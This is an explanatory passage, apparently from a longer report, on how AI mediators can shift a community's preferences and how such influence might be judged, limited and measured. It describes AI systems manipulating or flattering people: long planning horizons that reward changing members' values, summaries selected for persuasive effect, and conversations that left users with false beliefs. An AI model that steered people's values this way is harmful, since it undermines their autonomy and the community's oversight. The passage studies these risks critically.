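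The choice of which preferences to privilege doesn't have to be arbitrary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This could work well if framing had changed only members' forecasts, since better information could correct those. But if framing had changed their values, more facts might not settle which outlook was better. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone could reach such an ideal state of mind. If they are right, the cooperative could never ask its ideal members what they wanted.

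Inaction always meets the unanimous target, which Carroll and colleagues call Pareto Unambiguous Desirability, because inaction is never worse than itself. Kanwal and Tran object that in practice, following this target would often mean doing nothing. It does in the cooperative, because every month of framing loses 4 points by the original ratings.

The unanimous target can allow influence when there is a better option. Suppose a report that sets out plans for both staying small and expanding would score 7 by the original ratings and 5 by the growth-minded ones. Both scores beat those of a plain report. But the target still wouldn't identify a single best policy:

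| Policy over five months | Original ratings | Growth-minded ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reports every month | 30 | 15 |
| Reports with both plans every month | 35 | 25 |
| Reports with both plans for four months, growth framing for one | 30 | 29 |

Either of the last two policies passes, and each is better by one set of ratings. Someone would still have to choose between them.

Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable, so they propose governing it. One of their conditions is that people should endorse the influence when they look back on it with their final preferences. In the cooperative, this condition would rule nothing out. Members who were growth-minded after three months of framing would endorse the framing, just as members who kept their original outlook after three months of plain reports would endorse the reports. Kanwal and Tran also propose limits on manipulation, and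 in this case most of the protection would have to come from those limits.

### How far ahead the mediator plans

The real-time target chose plain reports over two months and framing over three. The number of steps over which an AI system adds up its score is its planning horizon. With a horizon of H months, framing wins when

2 + 9(H − 1) > 6H

which is true from the third month on. The first month costs 4 points and each later month gains 3, so a long enough horizon always repays the cost of changing people.

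Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version for situations with two possible sets of preferences and an influence that can't be undone. If people's average long-run score after the influence is higher than the highest average they could reach without it, the real-time target rewards the influence whenever the horizon is long enough. Members of the cooperative can change back, but the result depends on the same comparison, 9 against 6.

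A short planning horizon can remove the mediator's incentive to influence members' preferences, and it rules out any influence that takes more steps than the system plans for. But it also leaves long-term harm out of the mediator's planning. Suppose members would rate a plain report 6 every month. A sensational summary would get an 8 this month but make members distrust the mediator, so they would rate every later month 3. The summary scores higher over one month (8 to 6) but lower over two (11 to 12). Clickbait works in much the same way, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it.

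No horizon avoids both problems, and it can be hard to tell what horizon a system really has. A mediator might plan only one report at a time, but if its developer tests several versions for a year and keeps the one with the highest total ratings, the developer could still end up choosing a version that uses growth framing.

### Comparing earlier and later selves

The real-time totals also assume that a 9 from a growth-minded member means the same as a 9 from someone with the original outlook. Growth-minded people might simply give higher scores in general. If the cooperative halved their scores, framing would get 4.5 and plain reports 1.5. These members would still prefer framing as before, but its total would never catch up, because 4.5 a month is less than 6.

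Members could also exaggerate their ratings to get their way. Those who foresaw the effect of growth framing could rate it −100 now to stop it from winning. But if growth-minded members could adjust their ratings in response, they could rate it high enough to win. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end.

Philosophers discussed the same problem in individual lives long before AI made it a practical one. Parfit argued that people can't evaluate their lives from outside time, because every evaluation comes from a particular moment. He discussed two theories of what it is rational to do. On the "present-aim" theory, it is rational to follow one's current goals, which Carroll and colleagues compare to the initial target. On the "self-interest" theory, people should do what will be best for them in the long run. The second sounds more like what a community would want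 from a mediator, but it leaves open whose idea of "best" applies.

In 2019 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a compromise, in which a person making a decision takes a weighted average of what their different selves value. If the cooperative gives growth-minded preferences a weight of w, and the original ones the rest, then

value of a plain report = 6 − 3w

value of growth framing = 2 + 7w

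Framing wins if w is more than 0.4. This threshold is more informative than a yes or no because it shows members exactly what they disagree about. Carroll and colleagues call the proposal a significant step forward but doubt that people could choose the weights consistently. Members with their original outlook might give the growth-minded outlook a weight of 0.2 and choose plain reports. If a persuasive speaker then made them growth-minded, they might give it 0.8 and switch to framing, having followed the rule both times.

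A better formula probably can't settle which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues give two examples with the same mathematical structure. In one, an AI can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. He strongly objects beforehand, but afterwards he wants to see more conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once energised she favours it, even for times when she will be tired again. Most people would want the AI to leave the man alone, and many would want it to nudge the woman. But a formula that uses only people's ratings and how they change has to treat both cases alike.

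Suppose instead that the cooperative's shop has dangerous wiring. A plain report lists the fault among twenty other items, and a safety framing puts it first. At first members find the safety framing alarmist and rate it 2, but it makes them safety-minded, and then they rate it 9. All the ratings are the same as for growth, yet most people would now prefer the safety framing because bad wiring starts fires, a fact that isn't in the ratings.

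This strongly supports the fourth premise, if "neutral" means using only people's preferences and how they change. But a community may not need a neutral answer. People usually do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wants change, without any general theory. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could do something similar. A community could also use a fair process to choose the target, although Großmann replies that it would then have to define a fair process.

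The argument therefore shows that preferences alone don't define alignment in these cases, but some mediators can still be better than others. A mediator that invented comments and lost half the real ones would be worse than a plain reporter by both the original preferences and the growth-minded ones. Even where the two sets of preferences conflict, a cooperative that has openly chosen a target can check whether its mediator meets it.

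### From one person to a community

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could easily cover a community if θ stood for the community's combined preferences. The same equations would apply, but a community has problems that a single person doesn't.

Most basically, a community's members change. If a tenth of the cooperative's members leave each year and newcomers replace them, fewer than half of the original members will remain after seven years. A mediator that still served the initial preferences would mostly be serving people who had left. Unlike the would-be poet, who at least chose his own ambition, new members never held the cooperative's original preferences.

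The mediator can also influence who leaves. Suppose 40 of 100 members come to prefer growth framing, 30 leave because they can't stand it, and the other 30 stay but still prefer plain reports. A vote among current members would favour framing by 40 to 30, but among the original 100 it would lose by 60 to 40. Framing would look popular in a survey of current members partly because the members who disliked it most had left.

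Even with a fixed membership, people don't all shift equally. Suppose framing makes 60 of the 100 members growth-minded and has no effect on the other 40. The choice now depends on how the cooperative combines their preferences, as well as on when it asks:

| Combining rule | Before any framing | After a month of framing |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | N, by 6 to 2 | F, by 6.2 to 4.2 |
| Rating of the least satisfied member | N, by 6 to 2 | N, by 3 to 2 |
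| Majority vote | N, by 100 to 0 | F, by 60 to 40 |

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the gains are spread among members. Over time, permanent framing averages 6.2 points a month, barely more than the 6 from plain reports. Judged by the real-time target, it would overtake plain reports in the 22nd month. By then, 40 members would have given every month a 2, and they would continue to do so for as long as the framing lasted.

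Tessler and colleagues describe how researchers working on a predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried rules ranging from weighing everyone's preferences equally to considering only the most dissenting participant. The Habermas Machine itself combines rankings, because comparing the strength of different people's preferences is questionable and can reward exaggeration. The cooperative had both problems when it compared its members' earlier and later ratings. Rankings would avoid them, but without a common scale, nobody can say whether the gains to 60 members outweigh the losses to 40, or whether two good months make up for one bad one.

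To use any of these eight targets, a community therefore has to decide at least which moment's preferences count, whose preferences count, and how to combine them. For instance, "the final preferences of the majority" and "the initial preferences of the least satisfied member" are both possible targets, and in the cooperative they lead to opposite results.

### Three meanings of "long-term communal goals"

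A council that told its mediator to serve the community's long-term goals instead of its passing wants would still have to decide which preferences count. "Long-term goals" can mean what members will want later, what they now want for later, or what they would endorse at every stage.

Carroll and colleagues give an example that separates these meanings. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order her fast food.

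If long-term goals are what people will want later, the assistant should try to satisfy the later Alice. The easiest way might be to soothe her worries about her health, so that she eats badly and feels fine about it. A cooperative's mediator could likewise predict that members will want growth, then make the prediction come true by framing everything as growth. This definition of long-term goals is safe only if it counts what people would want without the AI's influence. But that would also rule out changes the members might be glad of, such as learning from a good summary that their plan won't work.

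If people's long-term goals are what they now want for later, the assistant should refuse to order the fast food. Communities often bind themselves in this way, for example by writing rules that a simple majority can't change. One advantage is that an AI mediator can't have influenced goals that members recorded before they first used it. But members have to set those goals before they know what the future will be like, and the goals will bind people who haven't joined yet. Some members may also want later members to decide for themselves. The mediator would then have to serve later preferences, but only those formed freely, and it would need a way to recognise them.

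The most demanding version counts only the preferences that members would endorse at every stage. In 2022 Pettigrew proposed a similar test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing how people judge, so he required them to approve of the nudge both before and after it. Growth framing passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's, which seems right.

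Pettigrew's test works well for ruling out a mediator that counts changing people's minds as success. It is much less useful for choosing what to do. Alice's assistant fails the test if it orders the fast food, because the earlier Alice objects, and also if it refuses, because the later Alice objects. The test can also protect whatever preferences people start with. If the cooperative's members already favored growth when the mediator arrived, permanent framing would maintain that preference and they would approve of it throughout, while a switch to plain reports would fail the test at once.

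A veto also treats doing nothing as the safe choice even when it isn't. Members of the cooperative with the dangerous wiring would object to the safety framing beforehand, so the mediator would have to keep listing the fault among twenty other items.

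## What makes influence on communal values legitimate

The food cooperative couldn't find a neutral way to decide which of its members' preferences should count, but its members might still agree that some ways of changing people's minds are fair and others aren't. Suppose one member wants a second branch after visiting a cooperative that has two. Another wants one because the mediator presented every complaint about queues as a sign of demand. Only the second has grounds to object to how she came to want it. A community could therefore judge a mediator by how it changes preferences, without deciding which preferences are right.

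This proposal has three premises:

1. Some changes in what a community wants are improvements.
2. What marks these changes is the process that produced them.
3. A community can specify a good process without relying on the preferences that the process produces.

### Improvement and legitimacy

Few people would deny that some changes in a community's preferences are improvements. If the shop has dangerous wiring, its members are better off wanting an electrician. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* adds that an AI system can do wrong by preventing legitimate changes in people's values as well as by causing illegitimate ones.

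The claim about process is weaker, because a good process is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good preference. Members could hear both sides, question an accountant and still vote for a branch that bankrupts them. They could also decide to fix faulty wiring because of an invented story about a fire. If "improvement" means that members come to want something better for them, a good process is only evidence of improvement.

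The premise is much more plausible as a claim about legitimacy, meaning whether members have grounds to complain about how the mediator influenced them. Members who lose money after a fair debate have made their own mistake, but those who believed the story about the invented fire have a complaint, even though their shop is now safer. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, similarly argue that parts of the democratic process have value apart from their results. A process standard can therefore test whether influence was legitimate, but it can't guarantee that the community will want the right thing, so the cooperative still needs someone to inspect the wiring.

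### Four standards for a good process

The third premise depends on what the standard is. There are four main candidates:

| Standard | Influence is legitimate if | Growth framing in the cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Members had accurate information and real alternatives | Fails if members get a false picture of the comments |
| Informed endorsement | Members would accept the influence if they knew about it | Fails if members object once they know |
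| Contest and reversal | Members could challenge the influence and undo it | Passes if any member can get a plain report in time |
| Deliberation | The change resembles what balanced human discussion produces | Unknown until someone holds the discussion |

Kanwal and Tran's version of the information standard, which they call epistemic integrity, is that an AI system should not, on average, increase the error in the factual beliefs that shape people's preferences. Suppose 60% of the cooperative's comments ask for lower prices. Members guess 50% before they read the mediator's report and 30% afterwards, so their error has grown from 10 points to 30. The mediator fails the test even if every sentence in its report is true.

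Accurate beliefs aren't enough to make influence legitimate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could lead this person to believe that the forest is scrubland, which the information standard would rule out. But it could also pressure someone who knows the facts into deciding that economic needs should come first, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view. Access to real alternatives would help with the pressure, since a person who also reads the case for the forest is harder to pressure, but most members of the cooperative read only one report a month.

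Informed endorsement covers more kinds of influence. The cooperative could show some members the instruction that produced the growth framing, along with a plain report, and ask whether they accept what the mediator did. Asking whether they like the mediator would be easier but much less useful. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

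The researchers also found cases where the harm seemed to have happened. In about 50, users had sent personal messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and they often regretted it immediately. One wrote, "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users had adopted false beliefs, and most kept believing them. People seem to notice when an AI's words don't sound like their own, but a false belief feels like any other belief. The study could detect only regret that users expressed in the same conversation, so some may have changed their minds later. Nobody had explained the AI's influence to these users, so the results don't refute informed endorsement as a standard, but they suggest it would be hard to apply, because someone who trusts the AI may not believe the explanation.

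Members can have a right to contest and reverse an influence without anyone having to guess what they would think. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people need recognised procedures for challenging important decisions, and that a lack of due process undermines even a technically correct decision. In the cooperative, a member could demand a new report before the vote, but only if someone noticed that the comments about prices were missing. Members can switch the mediator off in a minute, but its influence may be harder to reverse if they have already signed a ten-year lease on the second branch.

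*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the requirements for legitimate influence should become stricter as a system's power to shape preferences grows. They include endorsement, disclosure, the ability to contest and reverse the influence, and measures of well-being that don't depend on what people choose.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran combine several standards in a framework they call Constructive Alignment. The AI system tries to improve people's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change them. These limits include epistemic integrity, endorsement in hindsight, and inner coherence, which restricts how much conflict the system may create between people's passing wants and their lasting values. The system should also keep people's options more open the less certain it is about what they want. An uncertain mediator might therefore draw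 attention to a trial market stall before a ten-year lease.

The fifth limit, bounded influence, compares people's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline. If Δₜ is the gap in month t, the system must satisfy

Δₜ ≤ δ in every month, and Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

where δ is the largest gap allowed in any month and B is a budget for the whole period. Suppose support for a second branch would stay at 30% with plain reports, but growth framing raises it to 34%, 38% and then 42%. The gaps are 4, 8 and 12 points. If δ is 10 and B is 30, the framing breaks the monthly limit in the third month.

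These limits can also penalise legitimate influence. Suppose a clear report on the wiring permanently raises support for repairs by 5 points. The gap is then 5 points every month, and the total exceeds the budget of 30 in the seventh month, although the mediator changed people's minds only once and for a good reason. Kanwal and Tran intend the monthly limit to control the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap, so a mediator that moved opinion by 9 points overnight would comply.

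The choice of baseline also matters. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that alignment cannot be fully specified until someone decides which changes count as improvements. Their framework therefore still requires choosing among preferences. Its advantage is that a community would have to write down its choices, as a baseline and a set of limits, where members can see and debate them.

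### Comparing AI influence with human deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an AI's influence with the effect of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then take the survey again. The difference between the two surveys suggests how the public would change its mind if it had the time and help to think. People can accept this as a standard without first agreeing on which way opinion should move.

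The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, which had 2,460 participants in total. Six of the 12 topics concern US policy, including taxes, voting and energy, and the other six concern how AI chatbots should behave.

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans online for their own experiment. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to an AI, and rated the proposals again. The researchers randomly assigned about three quarters of participants to discuss the topic and the rest to chat about travel. They also assigned each person one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. Conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average.

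About 44% of the people who discussed a topic said the discussion had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on chatbots, counting moves in either direction. Some of this movement is probably because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

The researchers then compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both US policy (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01), but in the travel group it was significant for neither (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

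Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic caused the resemblance. That is probably right, but the travel group was only a third as large, so a weak association there would have been harder to detect. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another also don't prove that the groups differ, and the p-values don't show how closely the AI's influence matched the polls.

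The AI conversations differed from deliberation in one respect, because they did not bring opinions closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but did not change significantly after AI conversations (+0.03). The spread of opinion on US policy fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by 0.11 after AI conversations, although the rise did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

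Average shifts also can't show who changed their minds. Suppose four members rate a proposal, and the mediator might affect them in either of two ways:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| After, if everyone moves together | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| After, if people reconsider separately | 9 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The average and the spread are the same in both cases. When everyone moves together, the members stay in the same order, but in the other case Ann goes from the strongest opponent to the strongest supporter. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff et al., 2026) measured this reordering in two online deliberative polls, including the one that supplied DeliberationBench's questions about chatbots. People who deliberated changed places in the order more than people who only took the two surveys, on 97% of the questions in one poll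 and 93% in the other. The spread of opinion rose on some issues and fell on others, so a mediator that increases disagreement may still be doing what deliberation does.

Reordering alone doesn't prove that people thought carefully, since a mediator that confused everyone would also produce it. Goyal and colleagues found better evidence in the transcripts of a third poll, with 617 participants. When a group's members spoke in favour of a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move towards it, and the link was stronger when they gave reasons. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a community should look at the reasons people heard as well as how far their opinions moved.

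Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models to score well on their benchmark, because a model could learn the results of past polls and push users toward them without helping anyone think. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the same researchers say that a perfect correlation isn't the goal, but that a zero or negative one is a cause for concern. They recommend using other tests alongside theirs, because a model could move people in the "right" direction with bad arguments.

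Deliberative polls are an imperfect standard. Organisers have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and results go out of date. An AI could also do better than a poll by giving people important information that the poll left out. A town's mediator faces a more practical difficulty, because nobody has held a deliberative poll about the town's main street. If the town paid for one, it could use the result directly. Such polls are therefore more useful for checking a mediator on a few questions than for supervising everything it writes.

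### Who decides what is fair

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) makes a more general argument for relying on process. Gabriel and Keeling object to aligning AI with human intentions, or with the goal of being helpful, honest and harmless, because these targets give too little guidance when an AI serves many parties in different settings and rest on the wrong kind of justification. They argue that AI should follow principles that come from a fair process that can be justified publicly to people with different values.

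Großmann agrees that this is more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but replies that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. People disagree about fairness. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that a fair procedure respects claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose the town's 30 residents who can't walk from the nearest bus stop each have a claim ten times as strong as that of any of the other 970 residents, who all mildly prefer the closure. The 30 would always lose a majority vote. In a lottery weighted by the strength of claims, they would win about 24% of the time (300 out of 1,270). Someone has to choose between these procedures and decide how strong each claim is.

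Moving the problem to the rules can still be progress, because people who will never agree about the main street may agree to settle it by a vote. Losers often accept a result because they accepted the rules beforehand. But this works only if their agreement about the rules doesn't depend on the mediator.

### When the mediator shapes ideas of fairness

By framing its reports in terms of growth, the mediator can change what members of the cooperative count as a fair report, as well as what they want from the shop. They could check their standard of fairness against another, such as a rule for adopting standards, but the mediator may have influenced their opinion of that rule too. The same problem can arise for any further standard. This regress is the most serious objection to the premise that a community can specify a good process independently of the mediator's influence.

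DeliberationBench gives some reason to doubt that people's views about process are harder to change than their views about policy, which would weaken the objection. Ratings moved further on its chatbot topics than on US policy, and those topics include whether a chatbot should use people's past conversations without telling them. This may be because people answer less consistently about unfamiliar subjects, but the rules for an AI mediator are also unfamiliar to most communities.

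The cooperative could settle its standards before anyone uses the mediator, as Großmann recommends for alignment targets in general, but it would still need a way to amend standards that worked badly. Under a two-thirds majority rule, members whom framing had made growth-minded couldn't redefine fairness by themselves if they numbered 60 out of 100, but they could if they numbered 70. Requiring a month of plain reports before the vote would protect the standards better, because in this cooperative the framing wears off within a month.

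The cooperative could also ask outsiders to review the mediator, or hold it to standards that outsiders wrote. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using law to guide AI systems, partly because democratic lawmaking is, at least in principle, transparent, accountable and open to public participation. One shop's mediator is very unlikely to influence national law, but one that most of the country's councils used might. An AI reviewer from another company could be less independent than it looks, since Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how models from six companies changed people's views.

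Rights of dissent are the safeguard that depends least on what the majority thinks. Suppose any five members of a 100-member community can attach their own statement to the mediator's report or demand a plainly worded version. Even if the mediator's framing persuaded 90 members, the other ten could use these rights. The protection disappears only when fewer than five members object, perhaps because other dissenters have left.

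Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions and use them to strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. This would keep the mediator out of the vote on the fairness rules. But members form many of their ideas about fairness in informal discussion, so the mediator could still influence how they vote.

None of these replies ends the regress. But schools and newspapers also shape the ideas people use to judge them, and few people conclude that a newspaper can't be unfair. A community can make its standards much harder for the mediator to influence than its opinions about a second branch. So the premise is partly true, which is enough to make process standards useful.

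### Representatives who help to form a group

Some political theorists think we misunderstand representation if we assume that influence needs an excuse. Michael Saward describes representation as making claims. Someone claims to speak for a group, and in doing so offers a picture of it that people can accept or reject.

Disch (2011) notes in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* that political researchers expect representatives to respond to what people want, yet find that what people want depends on context. She thinks this expectation is at fault, rather than mass democracy. In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, she points to evidence that political groups form and define their interests in response to what representatives say and propose. On this view, called constructivism, representatives always help to form the constituency they speak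 for.

The 30 residents who can't walk from the bus stop may never have met. If a summary describes them as "people who need a closer bus stop", they might find one another, campaign to move the stop, and then support closing the street. If it describes them as "opponents of the closure", they might join the shopkeepers instead. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they could produce different groups with different demands. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* gives the general form of such claims as "x represents y as z".

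A constructivist would therefore not fault the town's summary merely for adding 40 votes. New Books Network reports that in *Making Constituencies* (2021), Disch calls concerns about manipulation overwrought because they rest on a mistaken idea of how representation works.

The constructivists are right that influence is not in itself wrong, but some mediators look worse than politicians because they have no rivals. In a town with three parties, residents hear three accounts of what the town wants, and everyone knows that each party is trying to win. Residents may hear only one account if the town relies on a single mediator, and they may take it for a neutral summary. Disch measures the legitimacy of representation by reflexivity, which is roughly how far the political system as a whole encourages people to question and object to the way others represent them. A mediator with no rivals would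 do badly on this measure unless residents had strong rights to contest its summaries.

Constructivism also has limits. The 30 residents had trouble reaching the bus before anyone described them as a group. A mediator that leaves them out has missed a real problem, even if nobody has yet made it a political demand.

### When two standards disagree

Suppose a town is about to vote on whether to ban new houses on its flood plain, and 40% of residents support the ban. The council gives a random panel of residents a weekend of balanced briefings, discussion and questions to experts, and support on the panel rises from 40% to 62%. The other residents read an AI mediator's summary, which contains no errors, and their support rises to 61%. The mediator's influence looks almost ideal if we judge it by how closely it resembles deliberation.

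The council then learns that the developer tested dozens of accurate summaries and chose the one that moved opinion most, which opens with a mother's account of how her son nearly drowned. When the council explains this to a random sample of residents, 70% say the mediator shouldn't have influenced them in this way, and support for the ban in the sample drops to 48%. The influence fails the standard of informed endorsement and would decide the vote.

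There is a good case for letting the vote go ahead. Floods kill people, and the town has reached almost the same view as its best-informed residents. Some of the drop to 48% may reflect annoyance with the developer rather than second thoughts about flooding. But only the totals match, because the panel changed its mind after hearing both sides, while many of the other residents changed theirs back once they learned how the summary had persuaded them.

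The council should probably withdraw the summary, publish the panel's reasons alongside the arguments against the ban, and hold the vote a month later. If the panel's reasons are good, they may persuade many of the same people openly. If they persuade too few, the town will allow houses on land that most of the panel wanted to leave empty, and a council that puts informed endorsement first has to accept that result.

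## Measuring and limiting a mediator's influence

The council in the flood-plain example could judge the summary's influence because it knew how far support had moved with and without the summary. A real council would have to estimate this, and the no-mediator baseline is hard to estimate because nobody can watch the same town vote both with and without the mediator.

### Comparing whole towns

Withholding the summary from a random half of residents measures the mediator's influence only if the two halves don't talk to each other. Suppose support for closing the main street would be 50% without a mediator, and reading the summary adds 8 percentage points to a resident's chance of supporting it. Suppose also that talking to neighbours who have read the summary adds up to 6 points, for readers and non-readers alike, depending on how much of the town has read it.

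| | Support among non-readers | Support among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the summary | 50% | – |
| Half the town reads it | 53% | 61% |
| Everyone reads it | – | 64% |

Researchers who compared the two halves would report an effect of 8 points. The mediator's full effect, the difference between a town where everyone reads the summary and one where nobody does, is 14 points. The comparison misses 6 points because of contact between neighbours, which has already raised the comparison group by 3 and would raise readers by another 3 if the whole town read the summary.

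Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes the same criticism of experiments that ask a teenager to quit social media while her friends stay on it. Her friends still show her posts, and quitting may make her lonelier. Institutions also adapt. News outlets may publish more of whatever spreads online, which reaches people who never log in. Similarly, if a council drafts the ballot from the mediator's summary, residents who never read the summary still vote on its wording.

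Felton recommends randomising whole groups, such as schools. A county with 20 similar towns, all considering a ban on building on flood plains, could give the mediator to ten of them. This makes the estimate less precise. If the drift in support in each town typically differs from the average by about 5 points, a comparison of ten towns with ten others has a margin of error of between four and five points, even if every resident answers the poll. The county would easily detect a 14-point effect but could miss a 2-point one. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes this trade-off for online markets and concludes that the reduction in contact is usually worth the loss of precision. That is probably right for mediators too, since an estimate of 8 points would be wrong even if it were precise.

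In their study of chatbots that help people reflect before a discussion, Li and colleagues kept all three members of each group in the same condition, so nobody who had used the chatbot could influence the comparison groups. Their results also depended on when they measured opinions. Before the discussion, chatbot users' opinions had moved by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.24 for people who had watched a video. By the end, the two groups had moved by 0.73 and 0.79 points, which is not a significant difference. Measuring only before the discussion would have suggested that the AI greatly increased opinion change, while measuring only at the end would have missed that people were changing their minds while talking to an AI instead of to one another.

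### Estimates without whole-town experiments

Most councils can't randomly assign towns to use a mediator. They can survey residents before and after using one, but without a comparison group they can't separate its effect from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. Goyal and colleagues faced this problem with one of their three deliberative polls, which had no control group of people who hadn't deliberated.

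The comparison group also needs an experience similar to the treated group's. Hewitt and colleagues had their comparison group chat with an AI about travel, because half of the study's topics concerned chatbots and just using one might change people's views of them. Asking participants whether they felt influenced can't replace a comparison group. Tessler and colleagues report that people who used the Habermas Machine almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, yet agreement in their groups rose.

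Simulated residents would be an inexpensive baseline if they behaved like real ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this against a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The researchers built AI agents from real respondents' survey records and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents didn't reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

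A council can also randomise the mediator's wording or the order of its list. If support is 64% among residents whose summary opens with cleaner air and 58% among those whose summary opens with the bus stop, the choice of opening changes support by 6 points. But if support would have been 50% with no summary, the two versions raised it by 14 and 8 points, and this experiment can't detect those increases because every resident saw a summary.

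Comparing residents who choose to read the summary with those who don't is a less reliable way to measure its influence, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) checked such comparisons against randomised experiments on the same populations. Even after adjusting for likely differences between the groups, the estimates were poor, and in all cases but one they pointed in the wrong direction.

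Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, propose using outside events instead. Suppose a mediator publishes the average of the latest poll and its own previous estimate. In March both are 50%, so it publishes 50%. By September, bad news about the plan has lowered its estimate to 30%, and then good news raises the latest poll to 50%, so it publishes 40%. Residents' support was the same in both months, but the published estimates differed by 10 points. If the next poll shows 50% after the March estimate and 46% after the September one, each point of difference in the estimate moved support by 0.4 points.

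In their general model, an auditor who sees only one step of history needs two such shocks in a row. The method also works only if the mediator's output depends partly on its own earlier output. If the mediator just publishes the latest poll, as the honest mediator in the earlier examples did, the estimate always equals the poll, and no amount of news can separate their effects.

The biggest problem with the method is that it assumes only the previous period matters, whereas in September residents might still be reacting to the earlier bad news. Cheng and colleagues tried it on American avocado sales, treating the price as the platform's action. When they allowed for one earlier period, they had data for every combination of past sales and current price, but when they allowed for nine, 73 of the 145 sales histories never occurred with a high price. A town that has used a mediator for years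 is likely to have the same shortage of data.

### How far a mediator could move people

The induced shift measures what a mediator did. Performative power, which *Performative Power* (2022) introduced, measures what its operator could do:

P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] over all people u

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what that person would do if the operator took action f, dist measures how different the two are, and E is the expected value. For a town's mediator, the actions could be all the accurate summaries it might publish, and the distance could be 1 if a resident's vote changes and 0 if it doesn't.

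Suppose that moving the mention of the bus stop to the top of the summary would turn 30 bus users from yes to no and 20 drivers from no to yes. Fifty of the 1,000 residents would change their votes, so the mediator's performative power is at least 5%, although the number of yes votes would fall by only ten. An ordinary experiment would detect only that net change of ten unless the council analysed bus users and drivers separately. A different summary might change more votes, so any experiment gives only a minimum for the mediator's performative power.

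Performative power also depends on reach. If changing the summary would alter the votes of 10% of its readers, and 40% of residents read it, the mediator can move at least 4% of the town. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a similar calculation for Google. If 80% of a shopping site's search traffic comes from Google, 70% of that arrives while the site ranks in the top two results, and a demotion would divert about 53% of those visits, Google can influence about 30% of the site's search traffic. Multiplying the percentages this way assumes that people don't affect one another, which is reasonable for clicks on a search page but much less so for a town's politics.

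A mediator could have high performative power but an induced shift of zero because its operator has never used that power. A council would still want to know about the power before renewing the contract. A mediator with no performative power could reduce its error only by learning what people want, because it couldn't steer their preferences.

### Penalties and short planning horizons

A developer who can predict how a mediator would shift opinion can train it to avoid doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on past clicks to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They scored each recommender by three sets of preferences: users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and those they would have developed under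 random recommendations. They trained the penalised recommenders to maximise all three scores together.

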